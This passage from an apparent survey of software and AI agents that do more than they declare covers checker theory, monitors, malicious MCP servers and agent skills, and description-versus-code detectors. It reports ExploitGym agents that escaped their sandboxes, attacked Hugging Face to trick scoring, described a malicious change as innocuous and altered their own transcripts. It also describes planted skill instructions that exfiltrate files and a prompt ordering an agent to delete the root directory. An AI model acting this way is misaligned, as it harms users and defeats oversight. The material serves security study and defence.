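`defiant` is contrived, and most developers have no reason to write anything like it. To see how often the problem arises without an adversary, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The programs were for a register machine, a simple idealised computer that holds whole numbers in a few registers and can copy, compare, add 1, subtract 1 and jump to another instruction. One of the available instructions was a forbidden operation, equivalent to uploading the table.

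The test under study ran each program for a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*, and cleared it if nothing forbidden had happened by then. To score the test, Pérez-Acle determined the true answer for each program only from firm evidence, such as the program halting or returning to an earlier configuration. The error rates exclude programs without such evidence.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. The test missed more of the unsafe ones as programs grew longer, so the table gives the results for the longest programs.

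| Horizon (steps) | Unsafe 24-instruction programs wrongly cleared |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |
| 128 or more | None |

At a horizon of 64 steps, the test missed two programs. Random programs that misbehave tend to do so early. At every program length, the median first violation came between steps 2 and 6, and the latest in the sample came at step 123. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions, using two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every one that misbehaved did so by step 6. A short test therefore catches nearly every unsafe program drawn at random, but for any fixed horizon an adversary can write a program that waits longer before misbehaving.

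The confidentiality rule requires a program to publish the same series whichever value a secret has. At horizons of 64 steps and above, the test for this rule wrongly flagged between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and the rate did not fall as the horizon grew. In all 5,434 false alarms at 4,096 steps, the program's two runs, one for each value of the secret, published the same endless series at different speeds, so one run was ahead whenever the test stopped. Comparing only the part that both runs had published would remove these false alarms, but it would also clear a program that leaks the secret by publishing a value in one run and nothing in the other.

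These figures are weak evidence about real software. A random register-machine program has no task, opens no files, loads no libraries and never checks the date. A real sales agent might read 50,000 rows before it has any reason to open a connection, so the 128-step horizon has no obvious counterpart. The 1.6% reflects how often the generator placed a forbidden instruction where the program would reach it. It does not measure how often developers misdescribe their tools, and Pérez-Acle warns that a different mix of programs would give different rates.

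The random sample also leaves out attackers, who matter most to a security reviewer and don't choose programs at random. Wu and colleagues' classifier attributed almost a fifth of the mismatches it found in agent skills to adversarial intent. One of Pérez-Acle's templates counts down from a chosen number before performing the forbidden operation. Starting the count at 63 delays the operation until step 129, just after a 128-step test ends. An attacker could just as easily make the code wait for a particular date or customer's name. None of this needs a program that refers to its own code or encodes an unsolved problem, so a checker may well fail on malicious code long before undecidability becomes the obstacle.

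### Rejecting what the checker cannot clear

A cautious operator might use a conservative checker and accept that it will turn away some harmless programs.

Hamlen and colleagues show that if static analysis must accept every compliant program and reject every other one in finite time, it can enforce exactly the decidable rules, such as "has fewer than a million states" or "writes no output in its first 20 steps". For an undecidable rule, a checker can enforce a stricter rule that is decidable. To ensure that programs eventually stop, for example, it can accept only those that stop within 100 steps. This excludes every program that runs forever, but also harmless programs that need more than 100 steps.

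Pérez-Acle's Theorem 4 adds the question of which programs the operator has to accept. Let $P$ be all the compliant programs, $O$ those that the operator is obliged to admit, and $A$ those that the checker does admit. The operator wants

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

so that the checker admits every obligatory program and no violating one. For the sales table, $P$ contains every program that never uploads it. The company might promise its analysts only that it will run programs built from an approved template, which reads the table, loops once over the rows and writes a report. Those programs form $O$. The checker can recognise the template from the text, so it can let $A$ equal $O$ and ignore the rest of $P$.

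By the theorem, a checker that always reaches a verdict can satisfy both conditions exactly when some decidable set $A$ lies between $O$ and $P$. If the checker may fail to reach a verdict on some programs, $A$ only has to be confirmable. This holds because the programs that a working checker admits form a suitable $A$, and a procedure that recognises a suitable $A$ can serve as the checker.

The difficulty is keeping $O$ small enough. If an operator promises to run every compliant program, then $O = P$, and no decidable $A$ will work when $P$ is undecidable. Exempting some compliant programs from this promise doesn't always help. Suppose users can mark each request as mandatory or optional, and the operator must admit every compliant program marked mandatory. Infinitely many compliant requests are now optional, but deciding which mandatory requests are compliant is as hard as the original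 problem.

To estimate how many safe programs a crude rule rejects, Pérez-Acle examined every possible program of a very simple kind, with three, four or five states. The checker admitted a program only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it, so it never admitted a violator. It admitted 71.9% of the 1,850 safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of the safe programs with five. The rejected safe programs all contained the forbidden operation in a place they never reached, and a bigger program has more such places. For confidentiality, where the rule was "publishes nothing at all", the share admitted fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

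For models this small, tracing which states a program can reach gives exact answers, so the losses come from the crudeness of the rule and not from undecidability. They probably don't carry over to working developers, since people, unlike random models, can adapt to a rule. A developer whose sales agent fails the check because an imported library contains an unused upload function can remove the function. A backup tool that uploads files only with the user's consent has no such fix, because a rule against any upload code rejects every useful version of it. The Linux kernel's verifier for small extension programs already makes this tradeoff by rejecting whatever it cannot prove safe.

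An operator can also check a program while it runs instead of predicting what it will do. An *execution monitor*, as Hamlen and colleagues describe it, runs alongside a program and intervenes when the program is about to break a rule. It can enforce "never upload the table" on any program, because it only has to detect the upload when it is about to happen. A third method, rewriting the program before it runs, can enforce some rules that no monitor can. Suppose a program must behave exactly as if a secret file in a folder did not exist. A monitor cannot tell from one run how the program would have behaved without the file. A rewriter can change the program so that every listing of the folder omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it.

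### The argument for structural limits

McCann's *The Two Boundaries* draws a stronger conclusion from undecidability. It argues that attempts to govern an agent's actions by judging its behaviour fail "structurally", and that a sound system has to restrict what its programs can do. The argument starts from two sets of actions, those a system can perform and those its rules cover. In one example, an agent has tools for email, database queries and web browsing, and a filter checks outgoing emails for sensitive data. The agent sends data out by putting the result of a database query into a web address and opening it in the browser, a route that nobody thought to check.

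McCann argues that adding filters will never reliably close such gaps because, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program complies with a policy. The proposed alternative is to separate computing from acting. *Intent-Driven Computing* develops this into a programming model in which code can calculate anything but cannot open a file or a connection directly. It must instead produce an *intent*, a finite piece of data that specifies an action, a target, parameters and context. A separate component, the governance interpreter, compares each intent with a policy, records the decision, and allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person.

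The sales agent would have to submit an intent such as "send this table to this address". The agent's manifest lists no network domains, so the interpreter would deny the intent. It is still undecidable whether the agent will ever submit that intent, but the operator no longer needs to know, because the interpreter only has to compare a short record with a list. McCann tried the model on a simulated refund agent, which produced 847 intents for 200 requests. The interpreter allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. In separate measurements, the median decision took about half a millisecond. This is fair evidence that the checks are fast, but the workload did not test them against an attacker.

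The design is sensible, but Rice's theorem shows that the alternatives fail only in the sense that they make at least one error on some program. McCann accepts that layers of imperfect checks can be safe enough for many uses, and applies the stricter standard only in settings such as medicine or finance, where one failure could be severe. The theorem also applies only when the programming language can express every computation. McCann acknowledges that behaviour may be decidable in a restricted language, though this limits what programmers can write in it.

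The argument is weakest on monitors. *The Two Boundaries* includes them among the methods that Rice's theorem limits, arguing that no monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a policy. A program may compute forever before its next action, so that action can't always be predicted, but Hamlen and colleagues show that a monitor can wait until the program attempts it. McCann handles this case by defining a monitor that can block an action as "no longer a monitor" but a governance boundary. Once blocking monitors count as structural, the claim that behavioural methods fail covers much less than it first appears to.

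McCann also calculates that if monitoring covers 99% of the routes by which a system can act, the chance that at least one of $n$ actions escapes it is $1 - 0.99^n$, or 63% after 100 actions. This assumes that each action independently has a 1% chance of taking an unwatched route. But a sales agent that reads a thousand rows through a watched file interface never escapes monitoring, and an attacker who knows about the gap will use it at the first opportunity. An action that escapes monitoring also need not break any rule.

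An operating system can deny network access to an ordinary Python program without changing its code, so Rice's theorem does not show that structural limits need a new programming language. McCann, however, says that systems which mix computing and acting, including most agent frameworks, would need rebuilding, and that no library or added layer could supply the guarantee. *The Two Boundaries* acknowledges that sandboxes restrict programs structurally, but claims two advantages over them: its language has no way to express a direct action, and its guarantees come with formal proofs. Both could be good reasons to prefer the language, but neither follows from Rice's theorem.

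McCann's *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) contains 454 computer-checked theorems about a formal model. They apply to a deployed system only if its software implements the model faithfully and no action bypasses the interpreter, for instance through a covert channel such as the timing of permitted messages. McCann compared the software with the specification on more than 70,000 random inputs and found one bug, on the 188th input, that ordinary tests had missed. The safety theorems also assume that the computing code performs no actions of its own. A later paper, *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026), replaces that assumption with a restricted compilation target and certificates checked at runtime. "Certified" refers to these runtime checks, not to a computer-checked proof.

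Even a perfect interpreter enforces only the policy it is given. If the sales agent may contact one domain to fetch exchange rates, it could hide client names in its requests to that domain without violating the policy. McCann concedes that a governed program can carry out a harmful plan if every step in it is authorised. *Mechanized Foundations* similarly concedes that routing actions through a checkpoint is decidable, but judging the meaning of what passes through it is not.

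Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, locates this limit more precisely, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and payments under three rules. The assistant must not exceed a daily cap on payments to any one recipient, must send nothing after the user revokes its access, and must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A gate that inspects each action before it happens can enforce the payment cap by keeping a running total, and the revocation rule by recording whether access has been revoked. To enforce the personal data rule, it needs a fallible judge, such as a language model, to decide whether a message contains personal data. Any such judge faces a trade-off between false alarms and misses. Ray shows that, with given information about each action, there is a lowest possible false-alarm rate at each miss rate, whatever method the judge uses.

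A gate also cannot make a program do everything it declared. Ray's example is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the program requests a payment, the gate has no way to determine whether a confirmation will follow. The gate cannot undo a payment it has allowed, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop a program that would have complied. The sales agent that omits its chart is a simpler case. An interpreter can deny every upload, but it cannot make the agent draw the chart its author promised. Structural limits therefore address only half of the inconsistency formula, the undeclared effects.

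### Code written after the review

All of these methods for judging code in advance assume that the reviewer has the program, which may not be true for an agent built on a language model. Suppose a reviewer approves the sales agent on Monday. The reviewer sees a prompt for a monthly summary, a list of tools, and a short loop that sends text to the model and runs whatever script comes back. On Friday the model reads the new table and writes a script to analyse it. The loop then runs this script on the sales data, though the reviewer could not have checked it on Monday because it did not exist yet.

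*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an agent's program as spread across prompts, tools, memories, policies and plans, some of which the agent writes or revises as it runs. A reviewer can still check the parts that exist before the run. In the paper's example, static analysis can examine a refund agent's tools and workflow and find that it could issue a refund before anyone has confirmed that the customer returned the item. Such a warning means that the configuration permits a bad run, not that one will happen. For the sales agent, the equivalent check on Monday would determine whether any of the tools, including the one that runs scripts, can reach the network.

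Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *SoK*, a survey of agent security research. The survey focuses on the "trust-authorization mismatch", in which an agent's permissions stay fixed while its trustworthiness changes with what it reads. They argue that an agent with external memory and repeated tool use can carry out any computation, so predicting whether it will take a given sensitive action is "mathematically equivalent" to the halting problem. To prove this, they give an agent a system prompt (standing instructions that come before any user's message) telling it to ignore all other instructions, simulate a machine $M$ on input $w$, and delete the system's root directory if and only if $M$ halts.

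For idealised agents, this is the reduction from the previous section with a prompt in place of code. It assumes an agent that follows the prompt exactly through a simulation of any length and has as much memory as the simulation requires. A real language model can lose its place in a long calculation or decline to delete the directory, and it can read only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that can run code could hand the simulation to an ordinary program, which would be far more reliable, but then the difficulty comes from the programming language and has little to do with the language model.

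A single reply from the model is also a finite computation, because the model performs a bounded amount of arithmetic for each piece of text and operators cap the length of replies. If the input and the random choices are fixed, running the model shows what it will say next. Undecidability arises only when the loop can continue without limit.

Shi, Du and colleagues draw two practical conclusions that don't follow from their proof. One is that undecidability makes it impossible to quantify an agent's risk in advance. But a question that is undecidable in general can still allow useful estimates for a particular agent. Voroshilov, for example, counted how often a simulated client-communications agent contacted ineligible people under two sets of instructions. Such a count may not hold for new situations, but that is because they differ from the tested ones, not because the general question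 is undecidable.

They also present the proof as a failure of static permissions, but it shows only that nobody can always predict whether the agent will *try* to delete the directory. If the operating system denies the agent permission to delete it, the attempt fails whatever $M$ does. Their better example is an agent with permission to read email, which can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. This is a serious weakness of static permissions, but it arises because the permission is too broad to separate the two uses, and it would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

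The same is true of Monday's review. Even a device that could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input would not help the reviewer with Friday's script, because on Monday the script does not exist and the table that will shape it has not arrived. With the Goldbach program, by contrast, the reviewer has all the code and still cannot settle the question. Hamlen and colleagues similarly distinguish an enforcement mechanism that lacks the necessary information from one that has it but lacks the computing power to use it. Pérez-Acle's theorems concern only a lack of computing power, since they apply to a gatekeeper that has the full code and unlimited time.

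Waiting can solve the problem of missing code, though not undecidability. Once the model has written Friday's script, a checker can read it before the loop runs it. The script is then an ordinary program, and if it is twenty lines that read a table and add up columns, a conservative checker may well be able to clear it. The model's randomness makes no difference at this point because, as Pérez-Acle notes, each program that a random process emits is itself fixed. But the loop must hold back every script until it has been checked, including any script that another script generates or downloads. Conventional software that installs its own updates has the same gap between the code somebody reviewed and the code that runs.

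Some agent behaviour never becomes a script. When a model follows the written instructions in a skill, it may call a tool directly after reading a sentence, leaving only the call to inspect. A check before each call can stop a forbidden upload, but it covers only one step of the agent's plan at a time. If the agent reads the client list in one call and sends a message in another, the checker needs a record of the first call to detect what is wrong with the second.

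## Incidents in which software did more than it declared

None of the programs in the following incidents encodes an unsolved math problem or refers to its own code. In the first incident, the tool did more than it declared because of a single added line.

### An email tool that copied its users' mail

In September 2025, someone with no connection to the email delivery service Postmark was distributing a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package was an MCP server that let AI agents send email through Postmark. *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (The Hacker News, 2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. That version still sent email as usual, but it also sent a blind copy of every message, hidden from the named recipients, to an address at an unrelated domain.

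Koi Security, a firm that sells tools for vetting software packages, discovered the copying. Its automated system flagged a change in the package's behaviour, and its researchers traced the change to a single line. According to Koi, the publisher had taken the code of Postmark's real MCP server from GitHub and released 15 versions that worked as described before adding that line. Postmark disowned the package in a statement that otherwise follows Koi's account closely. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, draws on information from Google's open-source security team and also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

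The amount of email the publisher collected is unknown. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day by guessing that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and treating those as 300 organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The weekly figure is doubtful because ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm, which 1,500 a week would reach in eight days. The number of downloads also does not equal the number of organisations using the package, and Koi does not name anyone who lost email.

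The publisher did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package, but the deletion did not help people who had already installed it. His motive remains unknown, but the formula from Shi and colleagues applies regardless of motive. The package was described as sending email to the people the user chose, but its code also had an undisclosed effect.

A manifest that restricted the tool to Postmark's own domain would probably not have prevented this, because a blind copy leaves through the same email service as the original. Wu and colleagues' capability list has the same limitation. But Koi says that nothing else changed between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16, so anyone who compared the two would have seen the new line without running into undecidability.

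### Cloned skills that later stole credentials

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a similar campaign aimed at agent skills. Zenity also sells security products, but much of its timeline is based on public records such as code histories and archived web pages.

On 2 July 2026 a GitHub user set up an organisation with nearly the same name as the makers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire code repository into it, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills had appeared on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Their files were still unchanged at that point, so the skills did what they declared.

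On 11 July the user added a new setup guide in seven places in the repository. An agent following it to install Paperclip would download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched 127 locations on Mac or Linux, and 108 on Windows, for passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that developers use to log in to other machines. It then sent whatever it found to the attacker. The main skill files still described ordinary Paperclip tasks.

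Zenity noticed the malicious skills on 1 August while testing a large batch of skills for a conference talk. Its tests recorded them searching for credentials. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the skills had been malicious for three weeks and had repeatedly appeared on the registry's list of trending skills. Users who had installed them still had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

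The same attacker had much less success on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Reviewers there caught one malicious package in under two hours and a second within one hour. Two packages are too few for a fair comparison of the registries, but PyPI's reviewers had the credential-stealing code itself to inspect, while the skills contained only instructions for fetching it.

The skills.sh counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills. Zenity stresses that this is not a count of people and that it does not know how many victims there were. One skill showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, when the copied repository was three days old, which is suspiciously fast and another reason not to treat the total as a measure of harm.

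### Changes after the review

Someone who reviewed postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15, or the Paperclip skills on 5 July, would have been right to approve them, but the approval went out of date when the software changed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the user later runs different code from the code the reviewer checked.

The change reached users by different routes. The publisher of postmark-mcp issued a new version, so anyone who stayed on the old one was safe. The owner of the Paperclip clone edited files behind an existing listing, which kept its name and the installs it had gained while harmless. Once the setup guide was in place, the attacker no longer needed to edit the skills, because the server could send a different program each time an agent requested one. Constantin's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026) reports that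 the security firm AIR demonstrated this last weakness in June 2026 with a harmless skill that relied on a web page AIR could rewrite after the scanners had cleared the skill. By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents.

An operator can guard against new versions and edited files by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved package and refusing to run anything that doesn't match. This check misses changes to remote content because the approved files stay the same. A reviewer can still reject every skill that downloads and runs outside code. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, checks for this behaviour when it analyses skills. Rejecting all such skills would also exclude many legitimate ones whose purpose is to install something.

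### Malware present from the start

Other publishers include malicious code from the first version. In November 2026 AIR reported that an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular skills for coding agents since July, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). The copies kept the functions of the originals, so users had little reason to suspect anything, but they also installed a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. One was still listed on skills.sh on 26 November, with three independent security audits marked as passed. A fingerprint would not have helped, because the package that the scanners cleared was already malicious.

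AIR found 487 affected repositories, and no other organisation appears to have produced its own count. According to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, 413 were surviving copies of the malicious skills. Of the other 74, 51 offered a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, 20 belonged to legitimate developers whose repositories the attacker had broken into, and 3 were fraudulent AI desktop apps.

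OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* identified 386 skills published on the registry ClawHub between 31 January and 2 February 2026. They were described as tools for automating cryptocurrency trading, but led users to run commands that installed malware, which stole passwords and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. All 386 communicated with the same control server, so they look more like one incident than 386.

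### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Intent drift can also happen when no publisher has planted anything. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI systems can break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research. Each agent had to break into one target program using one specified vulnerability, and was told that any other approach would count as a failure. OpenAI intended the agents to work in separate sandboxes, without contact with one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, a flaw that ExploitGym's creators estimate affects 30% to 40% of its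 targets.

Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online.

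The agents passed through another company's system on the way. The chief technology officer of Modal, a cloud provider, told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a Modal customer had left a service open that let anyone on the internet run code, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, and connected it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving each other messages, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

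Whether this was intent drift depends on what counts as the declaration. The agents had not submitted a manifest, but they had a written task with explicit limits, and attacking Hugging Face was outside that task on any reading. METR found that the agents themselves recognised this. The case therefore fits the definition used here, which covers what an agent does when it runs. It also fits Microsoft's definition, since OpenAI had not permitted the attack. It fits AgenticOS less closely, because there the agent presents a declaration and its code contradicts it. In this case OpenAI wrote the task, and the agents produced the harmful code during the run, long after any review of the original set-up.

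A checker that works from a list of declared capabilities would also struggle with this incident. The agents' job was to break into software, so that capability would have been on the list, but they chose the wrong target.

One episode in the attack meets even the narrowest definition of intent drift. An agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as innocuous, so the description and the code disagreed in the way that Shi and colleagues' formula describes. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, cites this in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* as typical of the most severe attempts to deceive people that the investigators found, and says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

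The agents also altered transcripts of their own work. METR found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, that showed a different command from the one that had run. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests. Even so, comparing an agent's behaviour with its task requires a record that the agent cannot alter.

METR's findings have limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR says that it took no payment and that all important redactions were disclosed. The three investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though it had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They did not catch the model lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

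### Which incidents become public

These reports show that software for agents sometimes departs from its declared task, and that this can happen through a new release, an edited file, a download, malware hidden in the original package or the agent's own choices. They can't show how common this is or what share of cases gets caught, because nobody can count the cases that went unnoticed. Each reported case became public because somebody happened to look, and in Zenity's case the occasion was a conference talk.

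These incidents are also a skewed sample because theft makes the news more often than carelessness does. Most of the mismatches that Wu and colleagues classified looked like oversights, but none of the planted cases above does. Koi, Zenity and AIR also have a commercial interest in alarming figures, and their biggest numbers are estimates or counts of installs, repositories and agents, not of confirmed victims.

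A larger collection of skills doesn't automatically give a better measure of intent drift. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 skills submitted to VirusTotal, and people may be more likely to submit files they already distrust. Palmer's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET examined 900,000 skills listed in public repositories and classed thousands as malicious. That count doesn't measure intent drift either, because a malicious skill can do what its description says and a harmless one can be badly described. Measuring intent drift requires comparing each skill's description with its code.

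## How often descriptions and code disagree in public registries

Researchers were comparing mobile apps with their descriptions a decade before AI agents had registries. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) searched the descriptions of 581 Android apps for sentences explaining why the app needed the address book, calendar or microphone. The program averaged 82.8% precision (the share of its picks that were right) and 81.5% recall (the share of relevant sentences it found), but it was not designed to detect lies. *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) also examined the code. Its tool, CHABADA, grouped 22,521 apps by topic and looked for apps that used phone functions unusual for their group. For example, a London restaurant guide sent users' phone numbers to an advertising service. The researchers judged 26% of the 160 most unusual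 apps malicious and 13% dubious.

### Mismatches in MCP tools

Shi and colleagues applied their inconsistency formula to 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers. They used only servers written in Python, which make up nearly 40% of working MCP servers.

Their detector, DCIChecker, works in two stages. The first gathers the information a language model would receive about a tool, along with the code that runs when an agent calls it. This includes the tool's main function, the developer's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests. About 85% of the tools whose calls the researchers traced went no deeper than two levels. DCIChecker never runs the code and does not follow calls into outside libraries, so it could miss an upload inside one.

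In the second stage, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025) compares the description with the code under two separate prompts, one to check whether they are consistent and one to check whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, even if only about the kind of mismatch, the model receives both arguments in a third prompt and makes a ruling. The third prompt includes an instruction to ignore nitpicks, so the model also decides how much an author has to disclose.

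The two prompts are meant to counter language models' tendency to go along with the way a question is framed. Shi and colleagues tested this on 400 hand-labelled tools, 197 of which were inconsistent. Their reported precision and recall imply that the first prompt alone flagged 97 tools and the second alone flagged 250. The same model could therefore have produced prevalence estimates for the same tools that differed by a factor of 2.6, depending on the prompt.

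Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description. Shi and colleagues suggest that some developers leave out the comment in the code because they don't realise the Python toolkit can use it as the description. DCIChecker examined the other 17,030 tools and flagged 1,907, which is 11.2% of those examined and 9.93% of the whole collection. Shi and colleagues emphasise the lower figure. The flagged tools were spread across 775 servers, or 35% of the total.

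About three quarters of these mismatches concern what the tool is for rather than hidden actions. The most common kind, at 35.4%, is a description that claims more than the code can do. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8%, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of those examined. This share is probably too low, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main problem. One tool is described as asking the user to confirm before it submits an order to a trading exchange, but its code submits the order immediately. Shi and colleagues label this both an overclaim and an undeclared change of state. Another tool, described as "Echo a message as a tool", returns the message along with a secret key from the server.

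The mismatches are also concentrated on a few servers. The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools make up 8% of all servers but have 60% of the flagged tools. On servers with more than one flagged tool, about two thirds of those tools had their server's most common kind of mismatch. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers reuse the same templates and documentation habits. If so, the 1,907 cases come from fewer separate mistakes, and fixing one template could remove several cases.

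### Comparison with ordinary code scanners

Shi and colleagues tested Semgrep and Bandit, two automated scanners that companies already use to look for security flaws in code. Both look for risky patterns in the code and do not compare it with a description. For one test, the researchers altered 280 tools whose code matched their descriptions to create 40 mismatches of each kind. The table shows how many of each 40 the detectors found, with an example of each kind. Except where noted, each example's description is "Search local files by name."

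| Kind of mismatch | What the code does in the example | DCIChecker | Bandit | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Also searches cloud storage | 38 | 6 | 1 |
| Overclaimed functionality | Searches only local files, though the description also offers cloud files | 40 | 9 | 1 |
| Misclaimed functionality | Deletes the named file | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Ambiguous functionality | Searches by name, though the description is "Process local files" | 26 | 1 | 0 |
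| Excessive resource use | Indexes the whole disk first | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| State change | Opens the folder's permissions to every user | 39 | 8 | 1 |
| Data leakage | Uploads the search query | 40 | 31 | 9 |

Bandit does well only on data leakage, where the code itself can look risky. A scanner that ignores the description is unlikely to detect an overclaim, because code that searches local files is ordinary. DCIChecker does worst on ambiguous descriptions, which also fit the formula least well. The test somewhat favours DCIChecker, because DCIChecker's prompts contain the same seven categories used to create the mismatches.

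On the 197 real mismatches in the hand-labelled sample, DCIChecker found 192, Bandit 34 and Semgrep 5. A version of MCPDiff, an earlier method for comparing MCP descriptions with code, found 90 after Shi and colleagues rebuilt it. But the researchers chose half of the sample from tools that DCIChecker had already flagged, and those tools supplied 192 of the 197 mismatches, so DCIChecker's score was guaranteed. The low scores for Bandit and Semgrep still show that these scanners rarely flag the mismatches DCIChecker finds, though not how many mismatches DCIChecker misses.

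### Correcting for missed mismatches

From the same sample, Shi and colleagues report a recall of 97%, meaning that DCIChecker finds 97% of the mismatches that exist. This figure is too high for the registry as a whole, but the sample contains the data needed to correct it.

Reviewers checked a sample of 200 flagged tools and 200 unflagged ones. They found 8 false alarms among the flagged tools and 5 misses among the unflagged ones, which gives a recall of 192 out of 197 in the sample. But unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one in the full collection, so each flagged tool in the sample represents about 10 tools and each unflagged one about 76. The five misses therefore need much more weight when estimating recall for the full collection.

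DCIChecker left 15,123 of the 17,030 examined tools unflagged. If it missed mismatches in the full collection at the same rate as in the sample, then:

$$\text{missed mismatches} \approx 15{,}123 \times \frac{5}{200} \approx 378$$

$$\text{correctly flagged mismatches} \approx 1{,}907 \times \frac{192}{200} \approx 1{,}831$$

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{1{,}831}{1{,}831 + 378} \approx 83\%$$

$$\text{prevalence} \approx \frac{1{,}831 + 378}{17{,}030} \approx 13\%$$

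So about 13% of the examined tools are probably inconsistent, and DCIChecker misses about one mismatch in six. Its 96% precision needs no such correction, because precision depends only on the flagged half of the sample.

Five misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, or roughly 120 to 870 missed mismatches. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 68% to 94%, and prevalence from 11.5% to 16%. The reviewers may also have misjudged some tools. If they could see DCIChecker's verdict while labelling a tool, they may have agreed with it too readily, in which case the true number of misses would be higher.

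The second prompt, which checks for inconsistency, flagged all 197 real mismatches, so the five misses occurred when the final ruling reversed a correct flag. A registry with people to review alerts could use that prompt alone and catch all of these mismatches, but about a fifth of its alerts would be false.

### Skills confirmed as malicious

*Do Not Mention This to the User* looked for deliberately harmful agent skills among 98,380 collected in January 2026 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both are community registries that list skills developers have published on GitHub.

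An initial scan checked the text of every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or code that downloads and runs a script. A language model, GPT-5.2, also checked the written instructions for attempts to manipulate the agent. These two checks narrowed the set to 4,287 skills, or 4.4% of the total.

The researchers then ran each of these skills in a sandbox for up to 60 seconds. They planted fake passwords and keys and recorded network traffic, file access and requests to the operating system. They invoked each skill three to five times with different inputs, including some that GPT-5.2 wrote from the skill's description. Sending the fake keys to an outside server revealed that a skill was malicious, since it had no legitimate use for them. Of the 762 skills that raised warning signs, reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the original collection.

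The reviewers agreed that 115 of the 157 skills (73.2%) did something a user could not infer from the documentation. Almost half of these undocumented behaviours were connections to undisclosed servers. The other 42 skills may have been malicious without any mismatch, like a skill that openly tells an agent to ignore its safety rules.

One skill, math-calculator, had a harmless description and a script that did arithmetic but also opened a reverse shell, a connection from the user's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the user's computer. Another skill was a near-exact copy of a legitimate one for making presentations. Its publisher had added three lines to a 484-line instruction file, telling the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to an outside server.

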